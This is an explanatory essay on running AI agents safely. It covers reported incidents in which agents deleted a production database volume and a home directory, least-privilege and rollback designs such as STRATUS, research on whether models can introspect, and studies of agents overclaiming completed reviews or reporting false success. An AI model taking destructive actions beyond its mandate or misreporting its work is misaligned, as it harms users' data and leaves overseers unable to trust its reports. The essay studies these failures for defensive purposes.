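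Models can also wrongly report that they have done damage. In May 2026, Railway customer danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent said it had erased a volume. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. A forum thread with an automated answer is weak evidence, but anyone in that position should check the volume before believing the agent.

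The confession also shows that the rules did little to protect PocketOS. If Crane is right that these rules match Cursor's published prompt and his own project rules, the model had them in its input and sent the request anyway. He concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A rule in a prompt can make a bad request less likely, but only a check in the API can block one.

### A safety test that deleted a home directory

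Four months later, a model destroyed files while testing a safeguard against doing so, as the developer Sebastien Guillemot (2026) describes in *Bad news*. His agents kept leaving files in /tmp, a directory for temporary data, so he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete the folder afterwards. The model then started an unrequested critical review of its design. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and Anthropic's software moved the work down to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

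Opus 4.8 noted that a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, could make the script delete data outside /tmp. It wrote a "safe" deletion script to prevent this and tested it on Guillemot's home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the test correctly identified the directory as dangerous. The cleanup step that followed used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home directory.

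The check gave the right result, but the cleanup step did not use it. Guillemot stopped the process too late and had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from version-control repositories, session logs and other leftovers. A throwaway directory outside /tmp would have tested the rule just as well without putting his data at risk.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed. It may have, but nobody has reported repeating the task with Fable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has made a similar mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which the model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the home-directory variable, but deleted the real home directory. In most of these cases, the user had given the model full access without a sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach.

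### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under least privilege, an old rule of computer security, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. If the PocketOS token had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion.

But someone has to choose those permissions, and the easiest choice is often the broadest. An agent's real permissions also include those of every credential it can read. ACS reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Railway's API handled the request the same way in either case. Giving the agent a narrow token does little good if a broad one is stored on the same disk. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, recommends giving each agent its own account, minimal permissions and an audit trail. With a separate account, investigators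 can at least tell the agent's requests from those of the company's ordinary scripts.

Least privilege can't help when the task requires a dangerous permission. An agent that manages storage has to be able to delete volumes. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. If one of those tools deletes volumes, the agent can still pick the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

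Separate credentials for staging and production limit where a mistake can do damage. If the agent had been able to reach only a staging token, it could not have accessed the PocketOS production database. Separate credentials do not protect production if both environments share a volume, or if the operator asks an agent to repair production.

### Previews, delays and copies

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can process a request and return the result without saving any change. This catches invalid commands and wrong targets. However, many services offer no dry run, and the preview covers only the immediate effect. In the PocketOS case, a preview reading "volume deleted" would have matched what the agent intended, so it would have helped only if it had also shown that the volume belonged to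 production. A preview also protects only if the command that runs afterwards is the one the agent previewed, as Guillemot's cleanup step showed.

Delayed deletion protects against an agent's mistake only if somebody notices it in time. If nobody had noticed that the PocketOS database was gone, Railway's 48-hour recovery window would have expired on a Sunday afternoon. The service may also be down until someone restores the volume. Soft deletion doesn't protect against overwrites, such as an agent replacing every customer's address with a blank.

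Snapshots, which are copies of the data at one moment, also protect against overwriting. Railway's documentation described daily, weekly and monthly backups, with monthly ones kept for 89 days, but one request removed access to all of them. Snapshots need to be kept in a separate account whose credential the agent cannot read. Even then, the operator loses any changes made after the last snapshot, and restoring it can erase good work done since the mistake.

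### Transactions with undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. Researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM built the system, which makes undo part of its control loop. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

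The central rule is called Transactional No-Regression. It measures how badly the system is doing with a single number:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. STRATUS runs each repair, which may take several commands, as a single transaction. It records the state, runs the commands and measures severity again. If severity has not risen, it keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the recorded state.

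In one of the paper's examples, a repair stops a service, patches it and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the patch is faulty and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity after any completed transaction never exceeds its value when the failure was detected. This holds because reading does not change severity, a kept repair cannot raise it, and undoing a repair restores its earlier value.

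The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no transaction exceeds 20 commands. It does not cover what happens in the middle of a transaction. The paper calls the climb to 30 "hidden", but it is hidden only from the other agents, and customers using the service at that moment would be affected.

The severity number also misses some damage. Deleting an unused backup triggers no alert, breaks no agreement and harms no machine, so the rule on its own would keep that change. STRATUS therefore rejects any action without a matching undo, or replaces it with one that has an undo, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also bans interactive sessions and chained commands. Chen and colleagues explain that they cannot check every possible shell expression but can check one Kubernetes command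 at a time. The safety of STRATUS thus depends partly on removing full shell access, and they concede that their rules may still miss some destructive commands.

STRATUS records each of the agent's changes on a stack, with the state to restore, and the undo agent works back through the stack mechanically. This requires no judgement by a model and does not rely on the repair agent's account of what it did. The method suits Kubernetes, where operators declare the state they want and the system works towards it, so undoing a change mostly means declaring the old state again. Doing so does not restore rows deleted from a database or recall a message sent to another company.

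Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of simulated failures. It repaired 9 of 13 in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next best agent, and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50.0%), where the next best agent repaired 9.2%. They also ran STRATUS with parts removed to find out what undo contributed.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
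| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

In AIOpsLab, repeated attempts helped little unless each began from a clean state. In ITBench, undo did not change the success rate, partly because of how the benchmark simulates faults. In eight of its problems, the fault did not return after a restart, so restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real failures.

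The AIOpsLab result is promising, but the gain was only six more problems solved out of 13. It also comes from the best of five settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The other four gave success rates between 33.3% and 56.4%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might need fewer second attempts. The whole guarantee depends on how exactly undo restores the earlier state, but the tests measured only how many problems were solved.

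### Which actions can be undone

STRATUS can refuse actions that have no undo because most of its repairs do not need them. An agent that handles e-mail or payments cannot be so strict. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions that change the world into three classes. An action is reversible if another action exactly restores the earlier state. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if nothing can reasonably make up for it.

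Changing the memory server's cache limit from 20 to 14 gigabytes is reversible, at least for the setting itself. Charging a customer twice for a subscription is compensable, since a refund returns the money but leaves both charges in the records. E-mailing the customer list to a stranger is irreversible.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the arrangements around it as much as on the command. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because Crane had to wait for Railway. With soft deletion, the same volumeDelete request can be undone for two days.

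Labels on tools are less reliable than they look. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe. His review was not independent, since he is a coauthor and mostly approved AI suggestions. Even so, an operator should hesitate to let an agent act unsupervised because of one such label.

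Restoring an exact copy of an earlier state can erase changes made since. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked in the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line. STRATUS avoids such conflicts among its own agents by letting only one write at a time, but that lock does not stop a human engineer from making changes. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that the problem grows when a single task touches files, a database and a web service, because each keeps versions in its own way or not at all.

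To compensate for an action, an agent must first find out whether it happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting requests succeed but dropping the confirmation before it reached the agent. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. Of the tasks they could normally complete, they recovered only 46.7% after a lost confirmation. Agents that just retried the request produced duplicates, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. An agent-side log barely helped, since it showed that the agent had sent the request but not whether the server had acted on it.

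One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose servers tracked them. Six of the other nine tasks had no protection against repeated requests, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of all trials with keys.

Irreversible actions can only be guarded against before they run. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. It also recommends judging undo by its consequences, because restoring a file on one's own machine does not withdraw copies the public has already downloaded. An operator can guard against irreversible actions by withholding the credential for them from the agent, so that it can only prepare the request for someone else to send.

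## What models can report about their internal state

If an agent lacks the credential for irreversible actions, a person has to send every such request. Most requests are harmless, so an operator may be tempted to involve a person only when the model reports doubt, for example when it states less than 90% confidence. The control program on the memory server would then be using a sentence written by the model as a measurement.

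A language model's report about its internal state is useful as a measurement only if it depends on that state. Models have learned from human writing how people describe their doubts and motives, so they can write a plausible sentence about their internal state even if that state did not influence the sentence.

### Inferring a setting from the output

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The last of the six steps it listed was reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no way of doing this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

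Their second example concerns sampling temperature, the randomness setting. The operator sets it for each request, and the model does not receive the value. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then told it that it did. At a low setting, it correctly estimated "relatively low", on the grounds that its replies had been consistent and accurate. At a high setting, it did not answer correctly. Comșa and Shanahan count such a correct inference as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

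Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too weak. Someone whose temperature was taken during sleep can correctly report a fever after seeing the thermometer, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues require privileged self-access, meaning that the model must report its internal state more reliably than an outsider could determine it with the same amount of computation or less.

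In one test, two GPT models and two Gemini models each wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged sentences written by other models. They did as well as the models that wrote the sentences, and neither group did better than random guessing.

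Temperature is hard for a model to introspect on because it takes effect only after the network has calculated how likely each next word is. The model that wrote a sentence could still have had an advantage, by comparing the chosen words with its own probabilities for them. The results show no sign that any model did this.

### Four criteria for introspection

A stricter test needs an internal state that leaves no trace in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such a test, carried out at Anthropic, and sets four criteria that a report must meet.

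The first criterion is accuracy. The report must be true. The second is grounding, which means the report would have been different if the model's state had been different. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual type of language model, fails the second criterion if it is only repeating what its developers trained it to write.

The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. This rules out Gemini's inference about its temperature. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, not just put the state into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, the answer "I am thinking about love" may only be a standard opening followed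 by the word they made more likely. Lindsey has indirect evidence that models meet this criterion but does not demonstrate it.

### Concept injection

In concept injection, researchers put a known state into a model and then ask it about that state. Lindsey first prompted a model with "Tell me about" and a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as they process text. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust.

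In a new prompt, Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected such a thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the dust pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. Control trials used the same prompt without the added pattern, so the prompt could not indicate whether there had been an injection.

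A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection, and only then named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which still allows a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no". It did not answer "yes" more often, so the injections were not simply making it agree.

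Lindsey's trials are good evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but a monitor that misses four out of five disturbances is of little use. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. The rate of false alarms depended on training. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, and models with only the initial training on text never detected injected concepts more often than they gave false alarms.

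An operator would probably ask a more general question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it answered "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested introspection. At these rates, if something disturbed the model in one conversation out of 100, it would answer "yes" in about 20 of the other 99, and only about 2% of its "yes" answers would be correct.

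The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of the model Qwen-32B. The model's default answer was that nothing had been injected, although its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%.

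*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training raised detection much further, to as much as 95.5% without false alarms. The model named the right concept only 71.2% of the time, however, and the paper also cites evidence that models often detect a change but make up its content. Operators should therefore trust a model's report that something is wrong more than its account of what is wrong.

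### How an injected change becomes a report

In a yes-or-no test, injecting a concept may simply push the model towards "yes". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoid this by using a prompt with ten labelled positions. They inject a concept at one position or at none, and the model must answer with that position's label or "none". They score only the first piece of the answer, so the model cannot infer the position from anything it has already written.

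Three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When there was no injection, Qwen and Gemma still named a position in 11% and 12% of trials, and Llama in 37%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts each model had located best in earlier trials. A trivial change to the prompt could also make a large difference. With the digits 0 to 9 as labels, Llama's false-alarm rate was 30% when the digits were in order and 87% when shuffled.

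Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the report, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. They ran each model on the same text with and without an injection, and copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other. They found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position, and that one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named.

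In one test, the gate heads' output came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' output came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In a second test, the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection. The models then tended to answer "none", even when the router heads carried the location. As with Qwen-32B, a model can deny any change even when it contains information about one, so its report that nothing is wrong is weak evidence that nothing is.

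### Training a model to report its own workings

Injected concepts are artificial, so these results may not apply to states that occur during normal work. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to report ordinary states for which there is an exact right answer. In humans, proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. An observer can check a person's report of where their arm is, but not their report of a thought.

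Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The conversation does not contain the answer, but the software running the model can read it.

Training changes which experts the model chooses, so answers recorded in advance soon become wrong. A model trained on them could improve only by learning which expert usually goes with which word. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the training step's own pass through the network. To test whether the model had learned more than these associations, he compared it with a lookup table that gives the most frequent answer for each word and layer.

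The main model had 32 experts per layer, so picking an expert at random would be right 3.1% of the time. The lookup table was right 19% of the time, and a model trained only on this question reached 70.5%. Models also learned to report the spread of their next-word probabilities and were right 53.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the table. They barely learned to answer some other questions. When asked what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert, the model was right 8.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the table.

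It is unclear whether the trained model reads its choice of expert or infers it from other information. When two experts are almost tied, rounding differences can change which one the network uses, even if the text is identical. In these cases the model usually named one of the two, but its accuracy in picking the one the network had used was roughly at chance.

The training did not produce a general ability to introspect. After learning to answer questions about its next-word probabilities, the model reported an injected concept in 20.6% of trials with an injection but in 34.9% of trials without one.

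### What the two sides have shown

Lindsey's results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues found that models not trained for the task had no privileged access to one particular setting, and they say that larger or better models may do better. Lindsey showed that some internal states can influence some reports, under conditions chosen to make this as likely as possible. Someone who read only the prompt could not have named the injected concept.

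There is also evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and others in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes whether models have such access as still debated, and its own results do not settle the question for models without special training.

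Song and colleagues set the more useful standard for an operator. Even if a model's reports about its state are sometimes grounded, the operator has no reason to rely on them when another source is more accurate and requires no more resources.

### Quantities with and without outside counters

Most of the quantities an operating system needs have such a source. The table includes tokens, meaning the word fragments a model reads and writes, not the API tokens that grant access to a service.

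| Quantity | Where to get it without asking the model |
|---|---|
| Tokens used | The software that serves the model counts them |
| Elapsed time | The system clock |
| Memory in use | The kernel's counters |
| Sampling temperature | The request that set it |
| Choice of experts, next-word probabilities | The serving software, if the operator can access it |
| Chance that a proposed action will succeed | No counter; only the success rate of similar past actions |
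| Reason for a decision | No counter; repeated runs can test a stated reason |

If the model needs one of the first three figures to plan its work, the control program should put the counter's value in the prompt. The program should also enforce any limit itself, so that a model limited to 50,000 tokens can't exceed that number even if it misjudges how many it has used.

Stated reasons are harder to check because no counter records them, but an operator can still test them. Suppose the model on the memory server reports that it cut the cache's limit because the reporting job was waiting for the swap area. The operator can run the model again on the same telemetry, with the waiting time changed to a normal value. If the model still makes the same cut across repeated runs, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete. This test needs a saved copy of the input and several runs, so it suits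 an investigation better than a decision due within a minute. The operator can also read the model's written reasoning, though that has its own problems.

The model's reported chance of success is the most useful figure for deciding whether the control program should call a person. An operator can check such reports only by comparing many of them with actual outcomes.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its statements of 90% are right 90% of the time, its statements of 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the statements into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

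ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in group b and N is the total number. Suppose the model on the memory server rates 60 changes at 90% and 40 changes at 60%. If 42 of the first group and 24 of the second succeed, the success rates are 70% and 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. This average understates the error in the first group, which accounts for all of the ECE and which the control program would apply without review.

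A low ECE does not make a model's statements useful either. In this example, 66 of the 100 changes succeeded, so a model that gave every change a 66% chance of success would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help anyone decide which changes to review. Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success received a higher confidence than every failure.

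Geiping's model shows that reporting internal quantities and stating calibrated confidence are separate skills. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions was 0.20 before the proprioception training and between 0.18 and 0.65 afterwards, depending on which questions the training had covered.

### Stated confidence in agents

Tests of agents have found errors well above 0.12. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were also poor at separating correct solutions from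 incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs first reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at more than twice the cost. But for GPT, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. However, because GPT's estimates only weakly separate good solutions from bad ones, most of the corrected estimates would be close to the average success rate of 35%. Hardly any would reach 90%, so a person would have to review almost everything.

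Agreement between models is not very reassuring either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before any work had started, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Confidence can be more informative at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high, but it distinguished successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with no more than 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often switched to another line of search, so their early confidence concerned an approach they later dropped.

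The same researchers also tested three of the models on tasks in a Linux shell, which are closer to system administration. The AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and rose to 0.79–0.87 at the end. The researchers suggest that shell commands leave lasting changes, which make it harder for an agent to switch to a different approach. These results are encouraging, but neither test covers the point at which the control program on the memory server needs an estimate, after the model has finished its analysis and before anything has changed.

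*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that overconfidence grows as tasks become harder, so a correction based on routine changes may fail in an unusual emergency. It also finds that 91.4% of the confidence figures stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. Raising a threshold from 90% to 91% could therefore send a large group of actions to review at once.

Developers can train a model to state better figures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on text-based games with a reward based on the Brier score:

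reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when c equals p. For example, stating 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7 lowers the average reward by 0.04.

This training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The ranking also improved, mainly because the model identified earlier which games it would lose. Still, only 56% to 66% of the early steps in the top 10% by confidence led to success, compared with 49% before training.

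An operator who can read a model's activations can use them to predict success instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted success from agents' internal representations and got better results than methods based on output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task. A separate program makes the prediction, so it is closer to telemetry than to a self-report. The program still has to learn from past outcomes, and an operator who rents a model over the internet usually cannot read its activations.

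### Acting on a stated 90%

The cost of overconfidence depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct unattended change on the memory server is worth 1 point, because it saves an engineer's time, and a wrong one costs 5. Leaving the change for a person to decide counts as 0. If the true chance of success is p, the expected value of acting is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

At 90%, the expected value is +0.4, so the control program should act. If changes that the model rates at 90% succeed only 70% of the time, the expected value is −0.8. Over 100 such changes, the operator would expect to gain 40 points but would lose 80 on average. The break-even success rate is five-sixths, or about 83%.

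A success rate of 70% is realistic for attempts in which a model reports high confidence. In the web-search tests by Li and colleagues, 62% of attempts failed on average. Flagging every attempt with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. These averages imply that roughly two-thirds of the attempts rated at 90% or higher were correct. The confidence figures ranked the attempts well, but a control program that treated them as actual success rates would still have lost points.

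The control program should therefore use the model's stated confidence only to look up a success rate. For each change, it can record the stated confidence, the type of change and the outcome shown by telemetry. It would act alone only when similar changes with similar confidence had succeeded clearly more than 83% of the time. Estimating that rate takes a fair number of cases, because a model with a true success rate of 83% could, through bad luck, succeed only 14 times in 20. The record has to start again when the provider replaces the model, since the same stated confidence may correspond to a different success rate in the new one.

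This method does not work for irreversible actions. If a wrong action loses 100 points instead of 5, the break-even point rises to about 99%. An operator would need around 300 successes with no failures to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 1%. Collecting that record would mean letting the model take irreversible actions before there is enough evidence to justify the risk.

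## What models report about their own work

Most of an agent's closing message describes what the agent did and what resulted, so it is easier to check than the agent's stated confidence. Agents also make claims about progress during a task. On the memory server, an agent might write "The copy is still running," and that claim has to match external state when the model writes it.

In 2026, several groups measured how often agents get these claims wrong. Their figures range from a few per cent to more than 80%, partly because some groups counted every run and others counted only runs that had already gone wrong.

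### Claims about actions

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents read every file a user asks them to review, and what they report when they don't. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. Two involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Every task was feasible, since the tools worked and the files fitted into each model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

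Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight were proprietary models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each running in its maker's command-line program. The other four were open-weight and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program then searched each transcript for text from the files. It counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Lines read by subagents, which do part of the work for the main agent, also counted. Even under this lenient rule, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

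Claude Opus 4.8, given a list of the untouched files, sorted the reports from these 774 runs. It found that the models admitted the review was incomplete in 152 reports, claimed a complete review in 409, and did neither in 213. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

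Counting only explicit false claims would distort the ranking. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, the fewest of the twelve models, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 54. Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 runs, but had no runs in which it simply left the gap unmentioned.

Each scenario also contained one to four planted defects, which show what the unread files cost the user.

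| What the agent did and reported | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came mostly from not reading the evidence, rather than from the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

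In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them made complete coverage more common, but the reviews that remained incomplete were no more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of these reviews did not disclose the gap.

These rates apply to large, nested collections of files. Smyth and colleagues chose such collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent that has to read three configuration files on the memory server would probably do much better.

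### Claims about results

An agent can report its actions accurately and still be wrong about the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports success but a program that inspects the environment finds that the task failed.

Advani's most quoted figure, 75.8%, is the share of failed runs in which the agent reported success. It comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated personal tasks such as paying a friend or ordering from a shop. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and separate tests check whether the task succeeded. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs in the public data because they always wrote "success", and also left out runs in which the agent wrote no status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them the agent had written "success".

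The 75.8% is therefore a share of failures, not of all runs or of all reports of success. The models were also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

Advani analysed 9,876 runs of eight more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent claimed success in its last message, for instance by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. In 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a human, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and human readers agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

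False successes thus made up 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false, and a control program that accepted them would record those failures as successes.

GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

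False success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone independently. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims. That is a reasonable guess, but only one domain had such a check, and it differed from the others in many ways.

### Why model judges accept false success

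Many developers have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five models in this role, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. On tau2-bench, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. Sonnet did no better when given the full task specification, which the agent had never seen.

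Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. A comparison of false successes ("Your refund has been processed") with honest failures ("I'm unable to apply that") supports this. Both kinds of run had failed, so a good judge would rate them about equally. But in every combination of judge and prompt, the judges rated the honest failures as much more likely to have failed.

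The closing message cannot be the whole explanation, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The rest of the transcript seems to carry similar signals, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies could still separate false successes from real ones well without the closing message.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to other programs and the best score was 0.54. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because they had to decide whether each task was complete and the test contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

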